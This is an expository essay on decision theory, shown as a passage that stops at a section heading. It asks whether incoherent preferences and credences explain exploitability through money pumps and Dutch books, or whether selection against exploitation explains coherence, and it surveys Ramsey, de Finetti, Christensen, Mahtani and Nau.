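# Does incoherence explain exploitability, or does selection against exploitation explain coherence?

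## Coherence, exploitation and three meanings of "downstream"

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An agent is coherent if its preferences or beliefs fit together. It is exploitable if it would accept each trade or bet in a series that, taken together, guarantees it a loss and someone else a gain. Incoherence and exploitability often occur together, and some writers call one "downstream" of the other. They disagree about which, partly because "downstream" can mean three different things.

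### Preferences and the money pump

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of one relation, "at least as desirable as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as desirable as B but B is not at least as desirable as A. The agent is indifferent if each is at least as desirable as the other.

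An agent whose preferences satisfy two axioms, or basic conditions, can rank any finite set of options in one list, ties included. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent finds one at least as desirable as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds A at least as desirable as B, and B at least as desirable as C, it also finds A at least as desirable as C.

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it will choose something whenever it has to. The philosopher EJT's *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album to the other. Adding a dollar bill to the egg may still leave them without a preference. If they were choosing between two pots of ten dollars each, an extra dollar in either pot would settle the matter. They are indifferent between the pots, but have a preferential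 gap between the egg and the album, meaning a lack of preference that persists when one option slightly improves. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. Many philosophers think that rationality permits them, because it governs only the judgments people actually hold and does not require anyone to form one.

Violating transitivity has a better-known consequence. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker choosing among cups A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and prefers the cup with less sugar in each pair. The difference between A and C is noticeable, and the drinker, who has a sweet tooth, prefers C. The drinker therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

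Now suppose the drinker starts with C and will pay one cent for any swap to a preferred cup. The drinker pays one cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The drinker then has C again but is three cents poorer, and the same preferences would allow another round. A series of trades that exploits an agent's preferences is called a money pump.

The one-cent fee assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some small amount to get it. Gustafsson defends this assumption. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because an agent can lose to a better-informed trader without having faulty preferences. A drinker who looks ahead can escape the simple three-swap pump, but Gustafsson constructs others that work even against agents with foresight. Preferences can also violate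 transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences. For example, an agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefer A to C. As Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the classic money pump does not cover such cases.

The drinker would have had the same cup and three more cents if they had kept C throughout. The three swaps are therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that another available course of action is better in some respect the agent cares about and equal in all the rest. Loss through a dominated strategy is waste, whether or not anyone else gains by it. Here a trader gains three cents, so the waste is also exploitation. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a similar example with pizza toppings and adds that the agent might spend time and effort instead of money. No one else gains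 from the effort of getting up three times for the same slice, so that effort is waste but not exploitation.

### Risk and expected utility

When a choice has uncertain results, the standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but is cumbersome, and has utility 5 in any weather. Walking without it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the theory recommends taking it.

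The distances between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes have utilities 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, their ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out these distances from preferences between lotteries. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

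The method works only if preferences between lotteries satisfy two more axioms. Independence requires that if B is at least as desirable as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as desirable as one that gives A with the same probability and C otherwise. The chance of C, which the two lotteries share, should not affect how they compare.

People often violate independence. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, someone will draw one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 on every ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, and many people now switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. This pair of choices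 violates independence because the only tickets that changed pay the same under both options. Whether the pair is irrational remains in dispute.

The last axiom, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as desirable as B. It rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

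### Credences and the Dutch book

The axioms so far concern preferences. The corresponding conditions for credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, are the laws of probability. No credence may be below 0. A logical truth must have credence 1. If two things cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. "It will rain or it will not" is a logical truth, and its two halves exclude each other, so the credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

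A bookmaker offers two tickets to an agent with credence 0.6 in rain and credence 0.6 in no rain. One ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the other pays $1 if it does not. The usual argument, which *Dutch Book Arguments* by Hájek sets out step by step, assumes that credences match betting prices, so the agent values each ticket at 60 cents and buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If both credences were 0.4, the agent would instead sell both tickets to the bookmaker for 80 cents and then owe $1.

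A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits an agent's credences. Economists have long known a closely related idea, arbitrage, which is a riskless profit from inconsistent prices, as when a currency trades at different rates in two markets.

The rain example illustrates the Dutch book theorem: if a person's betting prices break the laws of probability, someone else can assemble bets at those prices that guarantee the person a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no such set of bets exists if the prices obey the laws. Hájek stresses that the argument for obeying the laws needs both results. If people who obeyed the laws were just as open to sure loss, the danger of loss would give nobody a reason to obey them.

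A "sure" loss, though, happens only if the agent makes the bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and may refuse to bet if it does. An exploitable agent is one that could be made to lose money, and some exploitable people will still end up rich.

The word "coherent" also has two meanings. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, called credences coherent when they are not open to a Dutch book. Others call credences coherent when they obey the laws of probability. By the theorem and its converse, the two definitions pick out the same credences, so it is easy to confuse them. But if coherence means safety from sure loss, the question of which comes first is settled by definition. Only the second definition leaves the question open, so "coherent"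 here means obeying the laws of probability.

### Representation theorems and coherence theorems

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that ranking the lotteries by expected utility matches the agent's ranking. This result, called a representation theorem, lets us describe anyone whose preferences obey these axioms as behaving as if they were maximizing expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954. He didn't take probabilities as given, but derived both credences and utilities from the agent's preferences.

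Neither result involves loss. In the narrower use of the term, a coherence theorem shows that anyone who breaks the axioms suffers a specified loss. Arbital's definition has this form, and the Dutch book theorem fits it. But Arbital also counts theorems that only map consistent beliefs or choices onto a mathematical structure, and its list includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short online explainer, says that representation theorems about preferences are a subset of coherence theorems if the definition is loose enough.

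The choice of words has affected the debate about AI risk. Writers have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They then argue that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, and so will maximize expected utility. EJT examined the theorems usually cited and found that none establishes the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not concern dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does, but it constrains only credences. The complete class theorem, which links undominated policies to expected utility, assumes completeness and transitivity.

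Money-pump arguments connect preferences with loss, but EJT denies that their conclusions are theorems, because the arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent handles a series of choices. One could add those assumptions to the premises and call the result a theorem. The dispute would then be about whether real agents satisfy the premises, as it should be. EJT's title goes a little too far, since the Dutch book theorem is a coherence theorem on Arbital's definition, but the objection is sound for the expected utility axioms taken together.

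Representation theorems also leave open what is going on inside the agent. A theorist who can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability can also represent the same agent as failing to maximize it with credences that violate those laws. The proofs often run in both directions, from preferences to utilities and back, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating mathematical representation as grounding, in which one fact holds because of another.

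### What "downstream" can mean

The same warning applies to coherence and exploitability. Calling one downstream of the other may be a logical claim that one property entails the other. For betting prices, the entailment runs both ways, given the usual assumptions about bets, so it does not put either property first. Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, and geometry gives no reason to call the sides the source of the angles. The entailment is less secure for preferences. It holds for cycles under certain assumptions, but philosophers dispute whether it holds for preferential gaps.

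A second, normative claim is that one property makes the other a fault. Mongin distinguishes two steps in the argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that critics have attacked both. No theorem about bets can establish the second step. Someone could accept all the mathematics and still ask what is wrong with having a credence of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation if nobody is offering bets.

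The umbrella example suggests that the agent's fault exists before anyone exploits it. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, the agent calculates the expected utility of taking the umbrella as 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, although the umbrella is worth 5 in either case. The agent therefore values a certain 5 at 6 before anyone has offered a bet. On this reading, when Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a "cunning better" could take advantage of such a person, he was commenting on a fault already present. A critic may reply that overvaluing an umbrella does no harm until it leads to a loss, and that the possible loss is what makes it a mistake.

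The third claim is about what causes existing agents to be as coherent or incoherent as they are. EJT observes that the usual conclusion of a money-pump argument outside AI safety is that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, whereas within AI safety it is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. This prediction needs a mechanism, since people can violate a requirement of rationality all their lives. Arbital offers a conditional one: if the process that made an AI system so capable also removed the self-defeating behavior that humans can see, the system will probably look coherent to them.

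The answers to the three questions can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose some of a town's bookmakers post incoherent odds, and gamblers exploit them until they go out of business and only coherent odds remain. Logically, incoherence and exploitability went together in every shop. An observer may hold that the fault in a failed bookmaker's odds was their incoherence, and that the losses only exposed it. Exploitability is then downstream of incoherence in the normative sense. The same observer can hold that the town's odds are now coherent because exploitation removed the rest, which makes coherence downstream of exploitation in the causal sense. These views are compatible because the first is about what was wrong with one bookmaker's odds, while the second explains how the population came to be as it is. Someone could also hold the opposite combination, believing that odds are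 good only because they offer no sure profit to others, and finding that this town's bookmakers post good odds because they all learned arithmetic at school.

The answer to the logical question still limits what a causal story can explain. Exploiters can remove only the kinds of incoherence they can exploit, so if agents with preferential gaps can avoid every money pump, no number of traders will drive them out.

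### Three views

On the inconsistency-first view, incoherence is the basic fault and exploitability is a symptom of it. This mainly answers the normative question. On this view, the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are faulty whether or not anyone is there to bet.

The no-arbitrage-first view reverses the order by defining coherence as offering no sure profit to others. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) complain that other theorists treat the avoidance of arbitrage as a supporting argument, and make it the fundamental axiom instead. They hold that this axiom describes the rationality of markets directly, and that individuals appear to optimize deliberately as a consequence. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) extends the principle to individuals, small groups of competitors and large markets, none of which should give an outside observer a riskless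 profit.

On the selection-first view, when agents are coherent, it is because selection removed or changed the incoherent ones. Selection here means any process in which some agents or designs lose wealth, offspring or influence to others because of how they behave. It doesn't require a trader who exploits the agent. A bacterium that wastes energy can be outcompeted by more efficient ones even if nothing else collects the energy it wastes.

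## The view that inconsistency comes first

Anyone who holds that incoherence is the basic fault has to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences when nobody loses money. Most explanations start from a few sentences in Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability".

### What Ramsey meant

Ramsey had just set out axioms for rational preferences between gambles and derived the laws of probability from them. He wrote that anyone whose credences broke those laws would also break the laws of preference, such as transitivity. Such a person's choices would depend "on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey called absurd. He added the remark about a cunning better only after that.

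Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that incoherent credences can cost you money. Some take this to be the argument for avoiding them. As practical advice this is weak, since nobody has to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, adds that even a real danger of loss would not obviously show that anything was wrong with the beliefs as beliefs.

Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments, points out that good odds and reasonable beliefs can differ even when an agent is forced to bet. This is a problem for one attempt to save the practical reading, which supposes that the agent must post odds and that an opponent then decides the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. Suppose the agent must price a $1 ticket on a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and has no idea which.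 If the agent posts 50 cents, an opponent who knows the answer will win 50 cents for certain. If the agent posts $1, or nothing, the loss will be either a dollar or zero, and the agent may reasonably prefer the chance of losing nothing. But a credence of 0.5 still fits the agent's evidence much better than certainty that the statement is true or certainty that it is false.

On the other reading, the cunning better only illustrates a fault that Ramsey had already described. The text supports this fairly well, since Ramsey mentions the better last, after the charge of absurdity, and presents the laws of probability as extending formal logic, "the logic of consistency", to partial beliefs. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds this reading very plausible, if not inevitable, and credits it to Brian Skyrms. But the inconsistency Ramsey names is among preferences,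 like the coffee drinker's. Whether it is also an inconsistency among beliefs depends on how closely beliefs and preferences are connected, and defenders of the view have disagreed about that.

### One option, two prices

Skyrms treats the laws of probability as conditions for valuing betting arrangements consistently "no matter how described". Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that Ann will win a race, 0.3 that Bob will win, and 0.5 that one or the other will. The laws require the last credence to be 0.6. A bettor sells the agent a $1 ticket on Ann and another on Bob for 30 cents each, then buys a $1 ticket on "Ann or Bob" from the agent for 50 cents, which leaves the agent 10 cents down. If Ann or Bob wins, the agent collects $1 and owes $1. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The agent therefore loses 10 cents in every case, which is the difference, in dollars, between 0.3 + 0.3 and 0.5.

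The separate tickets on Ann and Bob together pay the same as the one ticket on "Ann or Bob", whoever wins. The agent has therefore put two prices on one thing, and the bettor has sold it at the higher price and bought it back at the lower. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, both of which guide choice. The bettor knows the agent's prices but nothing about the race that the agent doesn't. Armendt regards the betting as a drama that makes the inconsistency vivid, so the objections that cunning bettors don't exist, or that the bets may never pay off, don't apply to the inconsistency itself.

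Armendt does not derive the norm against a divided mind from the aim of getting what one wants, and doubts that anyone could find a more secure principle to derive it from. Other considerations can outweigh the norm. If someone offered you a fortune to hold inconsistent beliefs, accepting might be rational, but the beliefs you acquired would still be irrational. A person with a divided mind is also not necessarily crazy or blameworthy, since the inconsistency may be small and the situation complicated.

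This reading assumes that the value of several bets taken together is the sum of their separate values. Vineberg describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. The two bets together are then worth less to this person than the sum of their separate values, and that isn't inconsistent. Armendt treats this as an important objection that survives his defense of the argument, though he thinks the assumption usually holds. Smaller stakes make the problem less serious, but only up to a point, because, as Ramsey noted, people may be reluctant to bother with trifles.

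Vineberg also argues that some people are incoherent without valuing the same thing in two ways. Suppose someone has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and has a credence of 0.9 in it. If mathematical truths count as logical truths, the laws of probability require a credence of 1, but this person seems to have made only one judgment about one proposition. A defender of Armendt could answer that a $1 ticket on the theorem is bound to pay, so it is a dollar under another description, and this person values a guaranteed dollar at 90 cents under one description and at a dollar under the other. But the person could not have discovered that the two descriptions match without a very difficult proof. "Absurd" is a fair word for paying 60 cents for two tickets and selling their equivalent for 50, but it is much too strong for not knowing some mathematics.

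### Beliefs without preferences

Christensen agrees that the Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, but thinks it lies in the person's beliefs rather than in their preferences, where Ramsey, de Finetti and Skyrms locate it. If someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, the obvious complaint is about their beliefs. It is also a complaint about their preferences only if having a belief consists, at least partly, in having certain preferences. De Finetti did define credences by preferences between bets, and dismissed attempts to do without such a definition as remaining "at the level of verbal diarrhoea".

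But credences do much more than guide choices. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives several examples. A character in a film becomes more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. An athlete who doubts that she will succeed performs badly. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective medicine often get better, and not because of any utility-maximizing choice. If the same state of mind has all these effects, it seems arbitrary to define it by its effect on preferences alone.

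A more careful opponent might say that a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, and that shaping preferences is part of that role. Christensen replies that shaping other beliefs is part of it too. For example, strong confidence in rain normally brings at least equal confidence in rain or snow. The laws of probability are worth having as norms only because this link can fail. If a belief can exist without producing the other beliefs it should, there is no good reason to insist that it must always produce the preferences it should.

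Christensen then imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than rain or snow, something would surely be wrong with its beliefs. The fault cannot be in its preferences, because it has none, and nobody could exploit it, because it would not care about winning or losing anything. Christensen finds it a strain to suggest that the ultimate problem with its beliefs is that the agent would form inconsistent preferences if it came to have any.

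To see whether an agent could have beliefs but no preferences, Christensen suggests imagining that we gradually care less and less about more and more things. It doesn't seem that we would lose all our beliefs by the end. Someone might reply that the agent would still be disposed to form preferences in the right circumstances. But its psychology might rule preferences out, or the change that gave it preferences might destroy its beliefs.

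This is the strongest argument for putting inconsistency first, because the fault seems to remain even when exploitation is impossible. But it rests on an intuition that critics will not share if they think a state must be able to guide action to count as a belief. The only reply to them is that credences also do other things, such as support inferences.

### From credences to fair odds

Because Christensen rejects defining credences by bets, he needs another way to connect the two. He proposes that a credence sanctions certain odds as fair, meaning that it justifies the agent in judging them fair, other things being equal. For example, a credence of 2/3 in rain sanctions as fair a bet in which the agent puts up $200 against the bookmaker's $100 and wins if it rains, because a 2/3 chance of gaining $100 balances a 1/3 chance of losing $200. The agent need not accept the bet, since someone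 who dislikes risk, or who would miss $200 badly, may have good reason to refuse it.

Christensen next assumes that something is wrong with a set of odds if someone could work out a priori how to use them to inflict a sure loss. "A priori" means without finding out how the world has turned out. The condition matters because a bookmaker who already knows tomorrow's weather can beat anyone, including people whose credences are coherent.

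He concludes from this that if a single set of beliefs sanctions each of the odds in a defective set, something is wrong with the beliefs too. The condition requires a single set of beliefs because a bookmaker can also lock in a profit by betting with two people whose credences differ, and their disagreement need not be a fault in either of them.

The argument applies to the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain even if the agent never bets. Anyone can work out from these credences alone that the ticket prices they sanction guarantee a loss. The prices are therefore defective, and so are the credences that sanction them.

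A critic might suspect that the argument is circular, because the odds that a credence supposedly sanctions are those that expected utility theory recommends, and that theory already assumes the laws of probability. Christensen answers that people who could not state those laws can still see that being two-thirds confident makes two-to-one odds fair. He concedes that the argument is far from a conclusive proof. It supports the laws of probability by showing that they fit our more specific intuitions about belief and betting, which he thinks is how theories of good reasoning generally get their support.

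Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had earlier offered a similar argument, in which an agent's credences are the odds the agent regards as fair. As *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* summarizes it, if several bets are each fair, and fair bets add up to a fair package, then the package cannot guarantee either a gain or a loss. An incoherent agent therefore regards as fair a set of bets that cannot all be fair, much as a person with inconsistent beliefs accepts statements that cannot all be true.

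Vineberg doubts that credences match judgments of fairness as closely as this parallel suggests. Some agents have credences but no concept of a fair bet. Others may have a credence of 0.5 in a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, yet know that 50 cents is not the fair price of a ticket on it, since the ticket is worth either a dollar or nothing. Christensen's version avoids the first problem, because a belief can justify a judgment that the believer never makes.

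### Whether the fault is in the beliefs alone

The example of the person with $4 and a bus to catch is also a problem for Christensen. Credences might sanction each of two bets without sanctioning the pair, in which case a sure loss on the pair would prove nothing about the credences. In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*, Maher (1997) constructed rigorous versions of the arguments by Howson and Urbach, Christensen, and the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman, and concluded that none of them is cogent. Howson and Urbach, for instance, had tried to explain fairness through a basic notion of advantage, without mentioning preference or utility, and Maher argued that this attempt fails.

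Maher would give up Dutch book arguments and support the laws of probability with a representation theorem instead. Christensen replies that such a theorem shows only how we can represent the agent. To reach a conclusion about the agent's actual credences, we must also assume that the representation is accurate. Maher can assume this because he regards probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". But that again defines beliefs by preferences, and an agent with beliefs and no preferences would be a counterexample. So Maher may well be right about the gaps in the Dutch book arguments, but his replacement relies on a definition of belief that Christensen had good reason to reject. Christensen would keep both kinds of argument in a weaker role, treating defects in preferences as a sign of defects in beliefs.

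In 2004, Christensen tried to close the gap about pairs of bets by considering "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, so that a pair of bets is worth the sum of its parts to them. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in simple agents because such credences sanction bets that are certain to lose money, and concluded that the same credences are defective in everyone. Vineberg rejects the last step because the argument shows only that the simple agent's beliefs are defective in combination with its preferences, and the same beliefs might be harmless in combination with other preferences.

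The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* suggests answering this by elimination. For any incoherent agent, there could be a second agent with the same credences who cares only about making money from the transaction at hand, and who receives the offers that make up a Dutch book. The second agent makes a sure and avoidable loss while trying to get as much money as possible. Something has gone wrong, and since wanting money is not a mistake, the fault must be in the agent's beliefs.

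The elimination works only if the agent's method of turning credences into prices isn't at fault either. Vineberg asks why an incoherent agent must value bets by the standard rule for expected value, and how much of probability theory is already built into that rule. The philosopher Brian Hedden has described incoherent credences that lead to no sure loss under another way of calculating expected utility. So a Dutch book alone doesn't show whether the credences or the rule is at fault. The example of the agent without preferences gives a better reason to blame the credences, because that agent never applies a rule for valuing bets.

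### Sure gains

Hájek has emphasized a counterpart to the Dutch book theorem. If an agent's betting prices break the laws of probability, someone can assemble bets at those prices that guarantee the agent a gain. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book. The agent who loses 20 cents by buying both rain tickets would make 20 cents by selling them at the same prices. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

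Hájek's own solution is to consider favorable bets as well as fair ones, since a sensible agent would accept both. Someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would buy the two tickets for 40 cents each and make 20 cents for certain. Coherent and incoherent agents can then both make sure gains, but only incoherent agents will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

This restores the asymmetry between gain and loss, but Vineberg notes that an incoherent agent could still meet a generous bookmaker and end up richer. That is a serious problem on the practical reading of Ramsey, but it matters much less if the Dutch book is only a symptom of inconsistency. Bets that are all fair cannot guarantee a gain or a loss, so a sure gain reveals the same inconsistency as a sure loss. An agent surrounded by generous bookmakers is lucky but still inconsistent, like the person who accepts a fortune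 to hold inconsistent beliefs.

However, Christensen's premise about defective odds covers only losses, and the mirror theorem gives him a reason to widen it. Odds would then be defective if someone could use them to fix the result in advance, whoever profits. The simple agent also poses a problem for him because, as Vineberg points out, incoherence might serve that agent's only goal, which is to make money. Christensen has to answer that incoherence is a fault in how the agent represents the world, even when it helps the agent get what it wants. This answer is consistent, but he can't then prove the fault from the agent's interest in money.

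### Losing under every interpretation

If Dutch books are a symptom of inconsistency, consistent agents should not be vulnerable to them. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) describes an apparent counterexample. Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker gives her 80 pence in return for a promise to pay £1 if her credence is indeed 0.75. The bet is fair by her own lights, but she is certain to lose 20 pence because her credence is in fact 0.75. The bookmaker can work this out from her credences alone. Yet people can be uncertain about their own credences without being incoherent.

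Mahtani's solution borrows the standard definition of logical consistency. A set of statements is consistent if some interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Adding "some pencil is not a fish" makes the set inconsistent, because no interpretation makes both sentences true. Similarly, Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the statements in it.

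Alan, another of Mahtani's characters, has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He pays £1.10 for two tickets, one on each claim, and exactly one of them will pay £1. He loses 10 pence whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean, so he is incoherent. Mahtani holds that everyone who breaks the laws of probability fails this test. Charlotte passes because, if "credence" meant a number half as large as her actual credence, the statement she bet against would be false and she would keep the 80 pence.

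The account also deals with an argument for Reflection, a principle that requires people to defer to their own future credences. Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and have an irrational credence of 0.9. Supposing that this will happen doesn't change her present opinion. That seems sensible, but it violates Reflection and exposes her to a Dutch book. Early in the evening she pays a bookmaker 4 pence for a ticket that returns 20 pence if her later credence is 0.9. She also sells the bookmaker, for 70 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, which can be returned for a refund if her later credence is anything other than 0.9. If her credence does reach 0.9, she gains 16 pence on the first ticket but loses 20 by buying back an equivalent of the second for 90 pence, a net loss of 4 pence. If it doesn't,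 she loses the 4 pence she paid for the first ticket.

Some philosophers dismiss this case because beliefs held at different times need not be consistent with each other. But Mahtani doesn't have to rely on the passage of time, and on her account a parallel argument about a single moment fails too. The bets on Delia's later credence could pay out differently if their words meant something else. Suppose that, on some new interpretation, the sentence about her 10 p.m. credence were true although she had stayed sober, and the sentence about kebabs were false. The bookmaker would then never offer the last bet, and Delia would finish 86 pence ahead.

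*Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2022) argues that Mahtani's account does not support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and does not block the arguments she wanted to block. To see why the missing requirements might matter, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a ball is red all over and 0.6 that it is green all over. If they buy a $1 ticket on each color for 60 cents apiece, they are sure to lose money, because at most one ticket can pay. But if "green" meant "round", both tickets could pay, so the bets do not lose under every interpretation. Mahtani could reply, in keeping with her definition, that this person's mistake is about colors and not about logic, but many people would still call the two credences inconsistent.

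### What the view takes for granted

Defenders of the inconsistency-first view can criticize incoherent credences even in someone who never bets, or who happens to profit from them. They can also explain why losing to a bookmaker who knows only your credences is more embarrassing than losing to one who knows the result of the race. But they have to assume more than the Dutch book theorem to support these claims.

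Vineberg accepts a limited version of this view. If an agent values bets by the standard expectation rule, incoherent credences make its evaluations self-defeating, because it judges each bet in some set to be fair although the set guarantees a loss. This defect follows from the agent's credences and utilities, whatever goods it wants. It doesn't matter whether the agent refuses to bet or ends up on the winning side, because the criticism concerns its evaluations and not their results. But this version applies only to agents who value bets by that rule. To show that the credences are irrational by themselves, a defender must either show that rationality requires the rule or rely, as Christensen does, on the intuition about agents without preferences.

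The laws of probability also require certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. Vineberg doubts that rationality requires people to try to remove every such inconsistency, which for most people would be hopeless and even counterproductive. She also does not think that someone who avoids inconsistency by refusing to have an opinion is more rational than someone who weighs incomplete evidence and arrives at a credence of 0.5. An incoherent credence can therefore be the most reasonable one for a person to have, even though it falls short of an ideal.

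## The view that coherence means offering no sure profit

In 1937 de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and he proposed that "probability" had no further meaning. He therefore did not have to explain how faulty beliefs lead to bad bets. Under this definition, the basic requirement is that a person's prices should not give anyone else a sure profit.

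Nau and McCardle keep the requirement but drop the claim that the prices are beliefs. They start from the gambles an agent accepts, require that no combination of them loses for certain, and then derive probabilities and utilities. In this report, an agent that meets this requirement is "arbitrage-free", while "coherent" still means obeying the axioms.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose exactly one of a finite number of states, such as rain or no rain, will occur. A gamble is a list of payoffs, one for each state. Nau and McCardle call a gamble acceptable if the agent finds taking it at least as desirable as refusing it, at any small scale an opponent chooses. They also assume that an agent who accepts each of two gambles will accept both together. By de Finetti's theorem, exactly one of two things is then true. Either some combination of acceptable gambles loses money in every state, or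 some probability distribution over the states gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of zero or more.

For example, an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, so the agent gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't. The agent will also pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, and so loses 30 cents if it rains and gains 70 if it doesn't. Let q be the probability of rain. The first gamble has a non-negative expected value only if 40q − 60(1 − q) ≥ 0, which means q is at least 0.6. The second requires −30q + 70(1 − q) ≥ 0, which means q is at most 0.7. Any q from 0.6 to 0.7 satisfies both conditions, and no combination of the two gambles can lose money in both states.

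If the agent would pay 50 cents for the ticket on no rain, the second condition becomes q ≤ 0.5, which conflicts with the first. The theorem then implies that some combination of tickets always loses money. One such combination is a ticket of each kind, which costs $1.10 and returns $1.

Half of the proof is simple. If a distribution gives every acceptable gamble a non-negative expected value, it does the same for every combination of them. A gamble that loses in every state has a negative expected value under any distribution, so no combination of acceptable gambles can lose in every state.

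The other half uses the separating-hyperplane theorem. In the two-state case, each gamble is a point on a graph, with its payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and its payoff in dry weather on the vertical axis. The combinations of acceptable gambles fill a wedge with its tip at zero, and the gambles that lose in both states fill the lower left quarter of the graph. If the wedge misses that quarter, a straight line through zero separates the two. The line's slope gives the ratio of two numbers, neither negative, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities. With prices of 60 and 30 cents, a narrow range of lines works, one for each q from 0.6 to 0.7. With prices of 60 and 50 cents, the wedge overlaps the quarter, so no line separates them. When there are more states, a plane or higher-dimensional hyperplane replaces the line. In the 2025 book *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*,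 Nau describes the separating-hyperplane theorem as "where the numbers come from".

The agent with prices of 60 and 30 cents will buy a rain ticket for 60 cents or less and in effect sell one for 70 or more, but need not do either at 65. An agent can have incomplete preferences like these and still be arbitrage-free, so Nau and McCardle's standard is weaker than the expected utility axioms. They think incomplete preferences are the normal human condition. If people's preferences were complete, they argue, any two people who met by chance would start bartering and gambling.

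### An equivalence without a direction

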